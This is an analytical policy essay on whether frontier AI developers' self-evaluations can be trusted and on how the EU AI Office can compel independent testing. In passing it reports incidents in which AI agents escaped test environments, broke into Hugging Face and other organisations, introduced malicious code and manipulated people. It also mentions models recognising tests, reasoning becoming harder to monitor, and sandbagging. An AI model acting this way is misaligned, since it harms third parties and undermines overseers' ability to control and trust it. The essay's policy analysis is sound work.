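A developer can also mislead readers by choosing which accurate results to report. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 30% of attempts. Testers who run it ten times have about a 15% chance of seeing at most one success. If they run four batches of ten, perhaps with slightly different prompts that don't affect the success rate, the chance that at least one batch has so few successes rises to about 48%. A system card that reported only the best-looking batch would describe that batch accurately but understate how often the model succeeds.

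Readers of the card would have no way to notice this. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of an evaluation, or whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings. To check, an outsider would need to know what the developer promised to test and what it actually tested, and both are hard to find out.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety frameworks of twelve companies and found many commitments so vague that nobody could determine whether a company had kept them. This matters for selective reporting because if a framework promises "appropriate" tests, any set of tests in the system card will match it. The study scored the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which cover how a company identifies,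 analyses and treats risks and who inside it is responsible. The companies scored low, which the researchers concede may be natural in such a young field.

Companies have been uneven in keeping promises that are specific enough to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments in which companies did best on marking AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, and worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Companies may be more likely to keep promises that outsiders can check, since outsiders can look for a watermark but can't inspect a company's internal security. Watermarks may also be easier to provide, and the study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

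None of this evidence shows a developer leaving a bad result out of a system card. Stelling and colleagues studied published frameworks, and only someone with access to the internal test records could fully compare them with a system card. We therefore know that developers can report selectively, but much less about how often they do. Some have volunteered unfavorable results, as OpenAI did when it disclosed that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

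Martino Lena describes a less visible form of selection. A model's safety profile depends on dozens of decisions, which companies don't have to identify as decisions when they write up the results. Companies may also choose who gets access to evaluate the model. She mentions that Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, only days before Amodei committed the company to embedded outside evaluators. She accepts that both decisions may have been made in good faith, but a reader of the assessment can't tell whether they were.

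### Honest error

In 2026, several developers turned out not to know whether their test environments were closed, despite knowing their own models well.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Help Net Security reports that a misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. In June, an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this in September. ECO's *Bruxelas quer controlar riscos da IA sem perder terreno* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told the Dublin summit that agents had escaped from their environments over the summer, introduced malicious code and manipulated people.

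The simplest explanation is that people made mistakes. No company gains from having its model attack strangers during a test, and it is hard to see what either developer would have gained by leaving the connection open on purpose. Bad incentives may have contributed to the mistakes, for instance by leaving too little time to check the networks. Such mistakes undermine an assessment of hacking ability because the developer assumes that the test network is closed. If it is open, the test can cause the harm whose likelihood it was supposed to measure.

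Measurement errors attract less attention. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N, which means letting the model try a task several times and keeping the best attempt. For example, a model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Anthropic judged that the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low, and it began to track such gaps. An official evaluator could have made the same mistake, but two teams working separately are less likely to leave out the same technique.

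Sometimes nobody can assess a model's risk correctly in time. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the danger is low. Passing them doesn't establish that the danger is high, because answering questions is different from helping someone make a weapon in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that developers have more powerful models by the time the results are ready.

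Honest error also limits what liability can do. If the developer in the earlier calculation bears all the harm, so that s is 100%, its interests coincide with society's. But if it estimates p at 0.1% instead of the correct 1%, it expects to lose 100 million euros and gain 200 million, so it releases a model it should have held back.

Defenders of self-assessment can argue that the public knows about many of these failures because the companies found and published them. The argument has some merit, since companies bent on concealment would not do this. Since July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported cases in which models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden, according to Tahiti Infos. Anthropic also disclosed its missing elicitation techniques when few outsiders could have discovered the omission.

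The reply is weaker for the most serious case. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), its agents carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible. In the Medicare case, about three months passed before the government concerned heard of the incident, and Virkkunen has said that the Commission learned of some incidents from the press. The number of incidents that neither developers nor victims have noticed is unknown.

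Disclosure is also evidence of honesty, but honest companies can be wrong. The more candid OpenAI and Anthropic seem, the more their failures look like errors that good intentions didn't prevent. The damage so far has been limited. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said in Dublin that the incidents were not so big because the systems were not yet so powerful, but that this could change next year or later unless the industry did more work, according to Kleine Zeitung's *KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit?*.

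### The Boeing 737 MAX

Brundage and colleagues write that letting companies assess their own work has a mixed record in many industries. The best-known recent example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that it was too high.

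The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had certified the aircraft but had delegated much of the work to Boeing, as US law allows. Employees on Boeing's payroll checked on the FAA's behalf whether parts of the design met the rules. The reasoning was much the same as for self-assessment in AI, since the manufacturer had more engineers than the regulator and knew the aircraft better.

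The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives investigated the crashes and published its final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, in September 2020. It found all four causes in Boeing's case. Boeing was under pressure to catch up with a competing Airbus model, and it had promised one airline a million dollars off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. Boeing persuaded the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Its engineers assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and had called the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

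The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS until after the first crash. Regulators that delegate safety assessments can lose track of what they need to check.

Boeing had a lot to lose from a crash, but that did not correct its mistaken belief about the risk. The United States grounded the aircraft for twenty months, and the crashes cost the company many billions of dollars, a large share of the financial harm. If management had foreseen these losses, it would surely have paid for a second sensor input and more training.

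The comparison with AI fails in several places, however. The FAA had the legal power to approve or reject the aircraft and delegated part of that work to Boeing, so it could take the work back, and did so in part after the crashes. AI developers began assessing their own models before any public body was responsible for doing so. Aviation also has an accepted standard. A manufacturer must show that a failure that would destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, in practice about one in a billion flight hours. The AI Act contains no such number, and nobody knows how to measure a frontier model against one.

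A developer's assessment is also harder to trust than Boeing's because the dangers differ. A criminal using a chatbot looks for ways around its safeguards, and a model may recognise that it is being tested, whereas a faulty aircraft sensor does neither. After a crash, investigators can recover the flight recorders and reconstruct what happened, but a break-in planned with an AI model may leave nothing that points to the model. However, a developer that runs its model only on its own servers can withdraw it from every customer at once, while Boeing had to rely on regulators and airlines around the world to ground its aircraft.

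## Why governments concentrate on high-risk models

The usual argument for testing only some models is proportionality. Public testing is costly and intrusive, so governments should use it where a developer's wrong verdict on its own model would do the most harm. Testing every model would take far more experts than public bodies have, and it would give officials access to the secrets of many companies whose products could do little damage.

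### When a second opinion pays for itself

Suppose a developer has declared its model safe, and such verdicts are wrong with probability w. A public body can check the verdict at a cost of C, and the check catches a wrong verdict with probability d. Catching it avoids a loss of L. On average, the check pays when

d · w · L > C

Suppose, for example, that 2% of verdicts are wrong and that a check costing 2 million euros catches half of them. The check then catches a mistake in 1% of cases, so it pays for itself once the avoidable loss exceeds 200 million euros. If a model could help criminals do 10 billion euros of damage to hospitals and power companies, checking it saves 100 million euros on average, fifty times the cost. The average saving falls to 200,000 euros, a tenth of the cost, for a model that writes product descriptions and could do at most 20 million euros of damage.

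False alarms make checking more expensive. If the public body also delays 5% of sound models, at a cost of 20 million euros per delay, the average cost of a check rises by 980,000 euros. The check is then worth its cost only if the potential loss is nearly 300 million euros or more.

Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on how often the developer is wrong. If a careless developer's verdicts are wrong 30% of the time, even the 20-million-euro model is worth checking, because a check saves 3 million euros on average. A developer that expects a check also has more reason to test its model properly, a benefit the inequality leaves out.

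The main difficulty is that officials need to know how much harm a model could do before they decide whether to test it, but they need the test to find out. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that people often learn what a model can do only after its training, or even after its release. Regulators therefore select models by a proxy that they can observe early and that tends to correlate with danger.

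### Training compute as the EU's proxy

The EU's proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that this is currently the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. The paper says regulators should use it as a first filter and use evaluations to determine which safeguards a model needs.

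*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, gives four reasons for using compute. It correlates with ability, developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can verify it, and it tracks cost, which directs regulation at the companies with the most resources. The study describes the correlation with ability as imperfect but the alternatives as worse.

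There are two main ways to estimate training compute. The first is a common rule of thumb that multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that the Austrian regulator RTR arrived at the same figure. The second method uses the hardware. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second need about 29 days to reach 10^25 operations. A company that rents out the chips could confirm such a figure without seeing the model.

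*Article 51* of the EU's AI Act puts a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *Recital 111*, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The count covers everything the developer does before release to improve the model's abilities, including fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and using other models to generate synthetic training data.

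*Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. Developers usually know well before training ends, because they have to reserve the computing power in advance. The notification can include substantiated arguments that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects these arguments as insufficient, the model stays in the class.

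The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or signs of it such as the cost, duration or energy use of training;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
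- its results in benchmarks and evaluations, including its autonomy and scalability and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission must presume to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end users.

A developer that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new reasons. Developers of models in the class have duties under Article 55, but officials won't necessarily test those models. The Commission decides on each evaluation separately under Article 92.

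Illinois instead uses a developer's revenue to decide which companies its audit duty covers. Revenue is easy to check in a company's accounts, and companies with high revenue can afford an audit and usually have many customers. But a company's revenue doesn't show how dangerous its models are. A developer funded by investors can train a very dangerous model before it has sold anything, and a revenue test treats a large company's harmless models the same as its dangerous ones. From training compute, officials can learn at least something about the model itself before it is released.

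### What training compute misses

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper by the Canadian AI developer Cohere, disputes that more training compute necessarily means more risk. Cohere has an obvious interest in the matter, but Erben and colleagues, who defend the threshold, also write that the link between compute and ability has weakened.

One reason is that developers learn to train models more efficiently. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, an ability that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 in 2026, far below the threshold.

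Whether this is a serious flaw depends on the threshold's purpose. Erben and colleagues recommend using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced current models. For that purpose, the threshold should rise as the frontier advances, and models with only older abilities may fall below it. Belfield puts GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10^25 operations and considers a run of 2 × 10^29 possible by 2030. Such a run would use 20,000 times the compute set by the present threshold, and many unremarkable models would fall between the two levels.

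But if the purpose is to find every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as training gets cheaper, because the weapon stays just as deadly. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from March 2025, suggests a partial solution. Which models pose systemic risk may change over time, partly because society may adapt to more advanced models. Such adaptation is plausible for hacking, where defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. It is less convincing for biology, since people can't fix weaknesses in their immune systems as they can in software, and new vaccines take time.

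Distillation poses a different problem because a developer can train a small model to imitate a large one's answers, giving it much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. If the large model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train and the small one 10^24, the small one would fall below the threshold counting only its own training. Recital 111 includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, such as the large model's answers, but does not specify whether the large model's training counts too. Erben and colleagues think the Act's notion of cumulative compute would benefit from clarification, and they offer guidelines for attributing compute in cases such as distillation. Counting the large model's training would solve the problem when one company owns both models. But a company that has copied a rival's model by sending it millions of questions may not know how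 much compute the rival used, and it has little reason to disclose the copying.

Training compute also excludes the computing power used to run a model. Erben and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1, which got better results by working longer on each answer. GPT-6 Astra likewise needed more than a day to complete its attack on the browser, and its training compute didn't change in that time. Two services can therefore offer the same model but pose quite different risks, depending on how long they let it run.

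Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, present a larger risk than the threshold reflects. A developer can limit the harm from a closed model by withdrawing it when criminals start to misuse it, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, so a release based on a mistaken evaluation cannot be undone. The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. The Commission notes that the safeguards of such models are easier to circumvent or remove.

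The rule for companies that modify someone else's model is of little help here. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, a company takes on a developer's duties if its modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't determine or estimate the original compute, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations. Removing a model's safeguards takes much less compute than that, so the most worrying modifications are likely to fall below the threshold.

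Finally, some harms are small for each person but affect a great many people. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Commission, examines models that subtly favour a political view, reinforce prejudices about women or give wrong information about the climate. Any popular model can do this, even if it isn't at the frontier. The researchers consider it implausible that a model's reach alone could cause a catastrophe, but almost certain that these harms are already happening.

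The proportionality argument doesn't justify ignoring such harms. If a bias harms each of 100 million users by the equivalent of 5 euros, the total is 500 million euros, well above the 200 million in the example, and the probability that a developer has missed the bias may be much higher than 2%. A government therefore needs another reason to concentrate on weapons and hacking, and a good one is that university researchers can study bias by using the ordinary product, without secret knowledge or special access.

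### Designation and updating

The Commission can correct for the threshold's errors by designating a dangerous model that falls below it, or by changing the number through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers the Act gives it. No official decision to designate a model is publicly known. The threshold in the consolidated text of Article 51 was still 10^25 on 27 July 2026.

Pressure to change the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models goes back at least to the summer of 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the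 threshold among the year's priorities but ranked work on the systemic-risk criteria lower, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update and that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months.

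A higher threshold would exclude models that are no longer near the frontier, but it would also miss more of the efficient models that are near it. The Commission would then have to rely more on designation, which requires good criteria, so raising the threshold before settling those criteria would be risky.

Better measures of ability could help. A study in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining a model's scores on many benchmarks using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the few dimensions that explain most of the differences between models. A model that scores close to the leaders on those dimensions would count as having high-impact capabilities, whatever its training compute. However, developers can't run benchmarks until a model exists, while they can calculate training compute from their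 plans. It therefore makes sense to use compute for an early warning and benchmarks to correct it later.

### What nine other industries do

Selecting the right models does not settle who should test them. To address that question, *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines audits in nine regulated fields, eight in the United States and the ninth, large online platforms, in the EU. It divides each audit into three steps (developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it) and records who carries out each one.

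They then rated each field as low, medium or high on seven characteristics, using rough indicators. They judged uncertainty about risk by the length of international standards and the share still in preparation, the sensitivity of information by government secrecy classifications, and the cost of verification by how invasive the tests are. The other four characteristics were possible harm to third parties, market concentration, the specialised skills required and public attention. The table shows the average ratings and the number of auditing staff at the public body. It also gives that number scaled to an industry with $25 billion in annual revenue, their figure for generative AI in the United States in 2024.

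| Field | Average rating (1 = low, 3 = high) | Public auditing staff | Staff scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft certification | 2.43 | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical software and devices | 2.29 | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Large online platforms | 2.00 | no estimate | no estimate |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 | no estimate | no estimate |
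| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 | under 30 | 250–400 |
| Financial securities | 1.50 | 30 | under 30 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | under 30 | under 30 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | under 30 | under 30 |
| Advanced AI | 1.7–2.86 | | hundreds (recommended) |

Public bodies do more of the auditing themselves in nuclear cybersecurity and aviation, while private auditors do most of it for radio devices and company accounts. Stein and colleagues derive a three-step decision procedure from this pattern.

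1. Decide how critical the audit is. It is critical if the possible harm to others is great, the risk is uncertain, the information is sensitive or verification is costly. A critical audit needs an independent auditor, which means a public body or an expert whom a public body appoints.
2. Ask who has, or can efficiently build, the necessary staff, skills and access. This matters most when there are many audits to do and none of them is very critical.
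3. Choose the auditor whose characteristics fit the answers.

Each feature of a critical audit is a separate reason for public involvement. An auditor chosen by the developer may be lenient in order to be hired again, which is dangerous when third parties bear the harm. When the findings could serve as instructions for an attack, the auditor needs security clearance. Verification is difficult when testers need deep access and time with the model, and a public body with a legal mandate can insist on both. Uncertainty also matters, because there is no settled checklist for a private firm to work through.

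Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in critical-risk tests that require full (white-box) or partial (gray-box) access to a model's inner workings. Under public oversight, private firms could check a developer's management and most of its security, and run standard benchmarks through an ordinary interface.

They estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU would need hundreds of auditing staff, with up to a dozen people gathering evidence on a single threat. If twelve people spent a month on each of the four risks named in the EU's Code of Practice, each model would take 48 person-months. Ten models a year would then occupy 40 full-time auditors, and thirty would occupy 120, not counting the work of developing new tests or supervising private firms.

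The comparison has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They examined whether the type of auditor fits the type of risk, but didn't measure whether any of the nine regimes works well. Aviation counts as a field with strong public involvement, yet the FAA had delegated much of the work on the 737 MAX to Boeing. The staffing figures are very rough, and scaling by revenue raises the number of nuclear auditors from 40 to as many as 2,000.

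The wide range for AI matters more. AI would rank between financial securities and power grids at the low end and above nuclear plants at the high end, so the comparison can't establish how dangerous AI is. It does show how governments have tended to treat industries they considered dangerous.

Since July 2024, other researchers have proposed larger roles for both regulators and private auditors. Belfield suggested in September 2024 that regulators could eventually use independent tests to decide whether a high-risk model may be released. In 2026, Brundage and colleagues argued for private auditors, including for work that requires non-public information. Stein and colleagues had based their case partly on the small number of developers, which would keep the workload manageable for a public body. That argument is weaker now that tens of models are expected to pass the EU's threshold, unless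 officials choose only a few of them for in-depth tests.

### Objections to concentrating on a few models

Some people would say that governments should check every model. Smaller developers may have fewer safety staff, so their self-assessments may be wrong more often. A threshold for government testing also gives developers a reason to keep their models just below it. And if officials test only the famous models, they never learn how often developers' assessments of the other models are wrong.

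This is a good argument for checking more models, but not for giving each one the same check. Suppose an automated test costs 20,000 euros and catches only 5% of wrong verdicts. If 2% of verdicts are wrong, the test is worth its cost once the avoidable loss from a wrong verdict exceeds 20 million euros, a tenth of the figure for the expensive check. A public body could run the test on many models, examine a few at random in depth, and save most of its experts for the models that could do the most damage. EU law already tiers developers' duties in a similar way. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, with exemptions for open-source models, but only those whose models pose systemic risk must also evaluate them and reduce the risk.

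A more fundamental objection is that governments should regulate the uses of AI rather than the models. The same model can write a birthday poem or reject a job applicant, and its developer often doesn't know how it is being used. The AI Act originally regulated AI systems by their purpose, but legislators added separate rules based on training compute in response to large general-purpose models. *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation*, a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that these rules may favour particular technologies and business models and may not reliably capture the level of risk.

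This objection is right for many harms. Whether a hiring tool treats women fairly depends on the employer's data and procedures, so a test of the underlying model can't settle it. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, also think many harms are better regulated at the level of use.

Rules about use work only if the authorities can find the user and the user has something to lose. A criminal who plans to break into a hospital's network won't tell a regulator. And when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was still testing them, so there was no customer to regulate. Testing the model also costs less than testing each product when a dangerous ability carries over into every product built on it. If 10,000 businesses use the same model, one thorough evaluation can spare each of them from testing its hacking ability, which few of them could do anyway.

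## How the European Commission can compel an evaluation

In the EU, the European Commission alone decides whether to test a frontier model against its developer's wishes. *Article 88* of the AI Act gives it exclusive powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. National authorities can't use these powers, but they can ask the Commission to do so. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission if they think the developer has broken the rules. The Commission opened a channel for these complaints in July 2026 (*Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026).

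The Commission can request documents, test a model, order changes and impose fines. Developers can release a model without the Commission's approval, so this isn't a licensing system.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, left these powers over models in place. According to Mondaq, a legal information site, the AI Office now also oversees AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect a company's premises and interview people about such systems. The articles on models don't give it these powers, so officials may be able to investigate a chatbot more thoroughly than the model inside it.

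### Requests for information

Suppose a developer reports that its new model can't break into a well-defended company network. The Commission would normally begin with Article 91, which lets it request the documents that developers must keep under the Act and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may answer for the developer, but the developer remains responsible for what they send.

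In the example, officials might ask how long the model worked on the task, which tools it had and how the testers counted refusals. The answers could make it unnecessary for officials to run their own test. If the model had only ten minutes and no tools, the developer should repeat the test with more time and suitable tools. If the model had a week and good tools but officials still doubt the result, they have a reason to test it themselves.

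### Two grounds for a test

Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the AI Office two grounds for an evaluation. The Office can evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether the developer complies with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the Commission's scientific panel.

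The AI Office must ask for documents before it evaluates a model on the first ground, but the second ground contains no such requirement. The words "in particular" in the second ground also suggest that the Office doesn't have to wait for an alert. It could therefore test one of the most capable models soon after release without first requesting documents from the developer. People often describe an evaluation as a step that follows document requests, and *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, presents the powers as designed to escalate in sequence, but this is right only for the first ground.

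On either ground, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented. The Board can't veto a test, because the Act doesn't require its consent.

The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, according to the Commission's page *AI Scientific Panel*. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), they serve for two years at a time, may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and must publish their declarations of interest. The regulation also reserves at least four fifths of the seats for citizens of the EU and three associated countries.

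Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. A majority of the members must agree (31 on a full panel), and the alert must describe the facts and the panel's reasons. Once the AI Office considers the alert complete, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert, and it doesn't have to test the model.

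The panel may struggle to find the facts it needs, because its members can't demand documents from a developer and have to ask the Commission to do so. To make that request, the member in charge of the task needs the support of a third of the panel, 20 people, and must show that the task is impossible without the documents. The AI Office can refuse the request. An alert will therefore probably rest on public information, such as a system card, independent research or news of an incident.

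### What access the Commission can demand

Once the AI Office decides to evaluate a model, it may hold another structured dialogue, this time about the developer's internal tests and safeguards. The Commission can then request access to the model. Article 92 mentions only APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which could have led to long disputes about what else counts as appropriate.

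The Commission settled much of this in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Access can include:

- an API;
- internal access at the company, up to and including every level of access that its employees have;
- the source code;
- the model's weights;
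- the infrastructure on which the model runs;
- the means to inspect and change the state of the system while testers interact with it.

The Commission must specify in a formal decision what it wants, on what conditions and by what date. It can also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. Testers whose connection allowed only a few requests a minute, for example, could never have seen GPT-6 Astra's long attack on the browser succeed. The developer must also remove technical and other constraints that would materially impede the evaluation.

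Access to a model's weights matters most when testers suspect that the model is hiding an ability. With the weights, they can train the model further, stop it from refusing requests and examine its internal computations. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, cites METR's 2025 test of OpenAI's o3 model. METR warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have underperformed on purpose without METR noticing.

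The Commission can also order the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' work, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. A developer that could read the test questions might adapt the model to them, and the questions would then be useless for testing its next model. But without the logs, the developer would have fewer records for finding out what happened if a model escaped from a test environment, as several did in 2026, so the evaluators would have to keep good records themselves.

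The main limit on the Commission's access is that it must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". A developer could argue that officials don't need the model's weights to test whether its public chatbot resists jailbreaks. That argument would be harder to make about a test for hidden abilities.

### Who carries out the test

If the Commission appoints independent experts instead of relying on the AI Office's staff, it normally finds them through a public call. It can keep a standing list of experts and appoint people from it without a new selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire experts through ordinary public procurement.

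Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. It also considers the expert's earlier work for the Commission. None of these ties automatically excludes an expert. That leniency may be unavoidable, since many people who have tested frontier models did so under contract with a developer. Irregular, for example, has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic. The developer can object to an expert by giving written reasons, but the Commission decides.

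Experts must keep what they learn confidential and protect it with adequate security, and the Commission has to assess that security before appointing them. The regulation doesn't specify how strong it must be. Ordinary precautions may be enough for a few interviews and an API key, but a copy of the weights needs stronger protection because anyone who stole it would have the whole model. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the developer's servers, which the rules on internal access allow.

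### Orders and fines

If the test shows that the model in our example can break into well-defended networks after all, the Commission can use *Article 93*. It can request that the developer reduce the risk if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. It can also request that the developer restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these "requests", but a developer that ignores one can face a fine.

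Under Article 93, the Commission needs an evaluation before it can request safeguards against a systemic risk, but the text doesn't expressly require one before a withdrawal, which is much harsher. The Commission can also request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and representatives in the EU. That provision doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. The Commission can still fine a developer for breaching Article 55, but it would have to base an order to fix the breach on another part of Article 93.

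The AI Office can hold a structured dialogue at this stage too. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and end the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, in which companies often settle cases by changing their behaviour, without a finding that they broke the law. He adds that vague assurances at this stage would show developers that the AI Office is reluctant to confront them.

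In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest and a preliminary finding that the developer has infringed the Act.

*Article 101* sets the same maximum fine for refusing access as for the other breaches it lists, 3% of annual turnover or 15 million euros. Christoph instead gives a maximum of 1% or 7.5 million euros for developers that deny access or fail to answer requests for information. These lower figures probably come from Article 99(5), which, as Mondaq explains, covers false information that companies give to national authorities and certification bodies about AI systems.

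For a developer with annual sales of 40 billion euros, the lower ceiling would be 400 million euros instead of 1.2 billion. A developer hiding a violation might then lose less by refusing the evaluation and paying the smaller fine than by letting the testers in and receiving the full fine for what they found. A single maximum removes that advantage, at least in theory.

The Commission can only fine a developer that acted intentionally or negligently, and it must first open the case to the developer's defence:

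1. It sends the developer its preliminary findings.
2. The developer has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes with evidence.
3. The developer can see every document that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the rest of the file under strict conditions, apart from the Commission's internal papers.
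4. The Commission decides, and takes into account how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and which commitments the developer has made, including under the Code of Practice.
5. The developer can go to the Court of Justice of the EU, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

*Article 94* also gives developers the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's general product rules. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts this period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time in court.

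### From the draft to the final text

The Commission published a draft implementing regulation in March 2026. Uuk welcomed the draft's broad access powers, logging rule and interim measures, and asked for changes to other parts. The final text adopted only a few of those changes.

| What Uuk asked for in April | The final regulation |
|---|---|
| Experts declare their interests over the past three years, in public | Experts must declare their interests, but the regulation sets no period and doesn't require publication |
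| The Commission must dismiss an expert who is no longer independent | It may do so |
| Experts may not work for a developer for 12 months after an appointment | No such rule |
| Interim measures expressly cover models already on sale, and remain available once proceedings are open | The Commission can order them before it opens proceedings; no express mention of models already on sale |
| Complainants' names stay confidential | No specific protection |
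| Clear rules on periodic penalty payments, which grow until a developer complies | The text mentions such payments but gives no grounds or amounts |
| The Commission publishes summaries of its findings, and outsiders can submit evidence | No such rules |
| Evaluations last long enough for the model's complexity and risk | No minimum length |
| Testers get the model both with and without its safeguards | Not mentioned, though access to weights and employee-level access may cover it |

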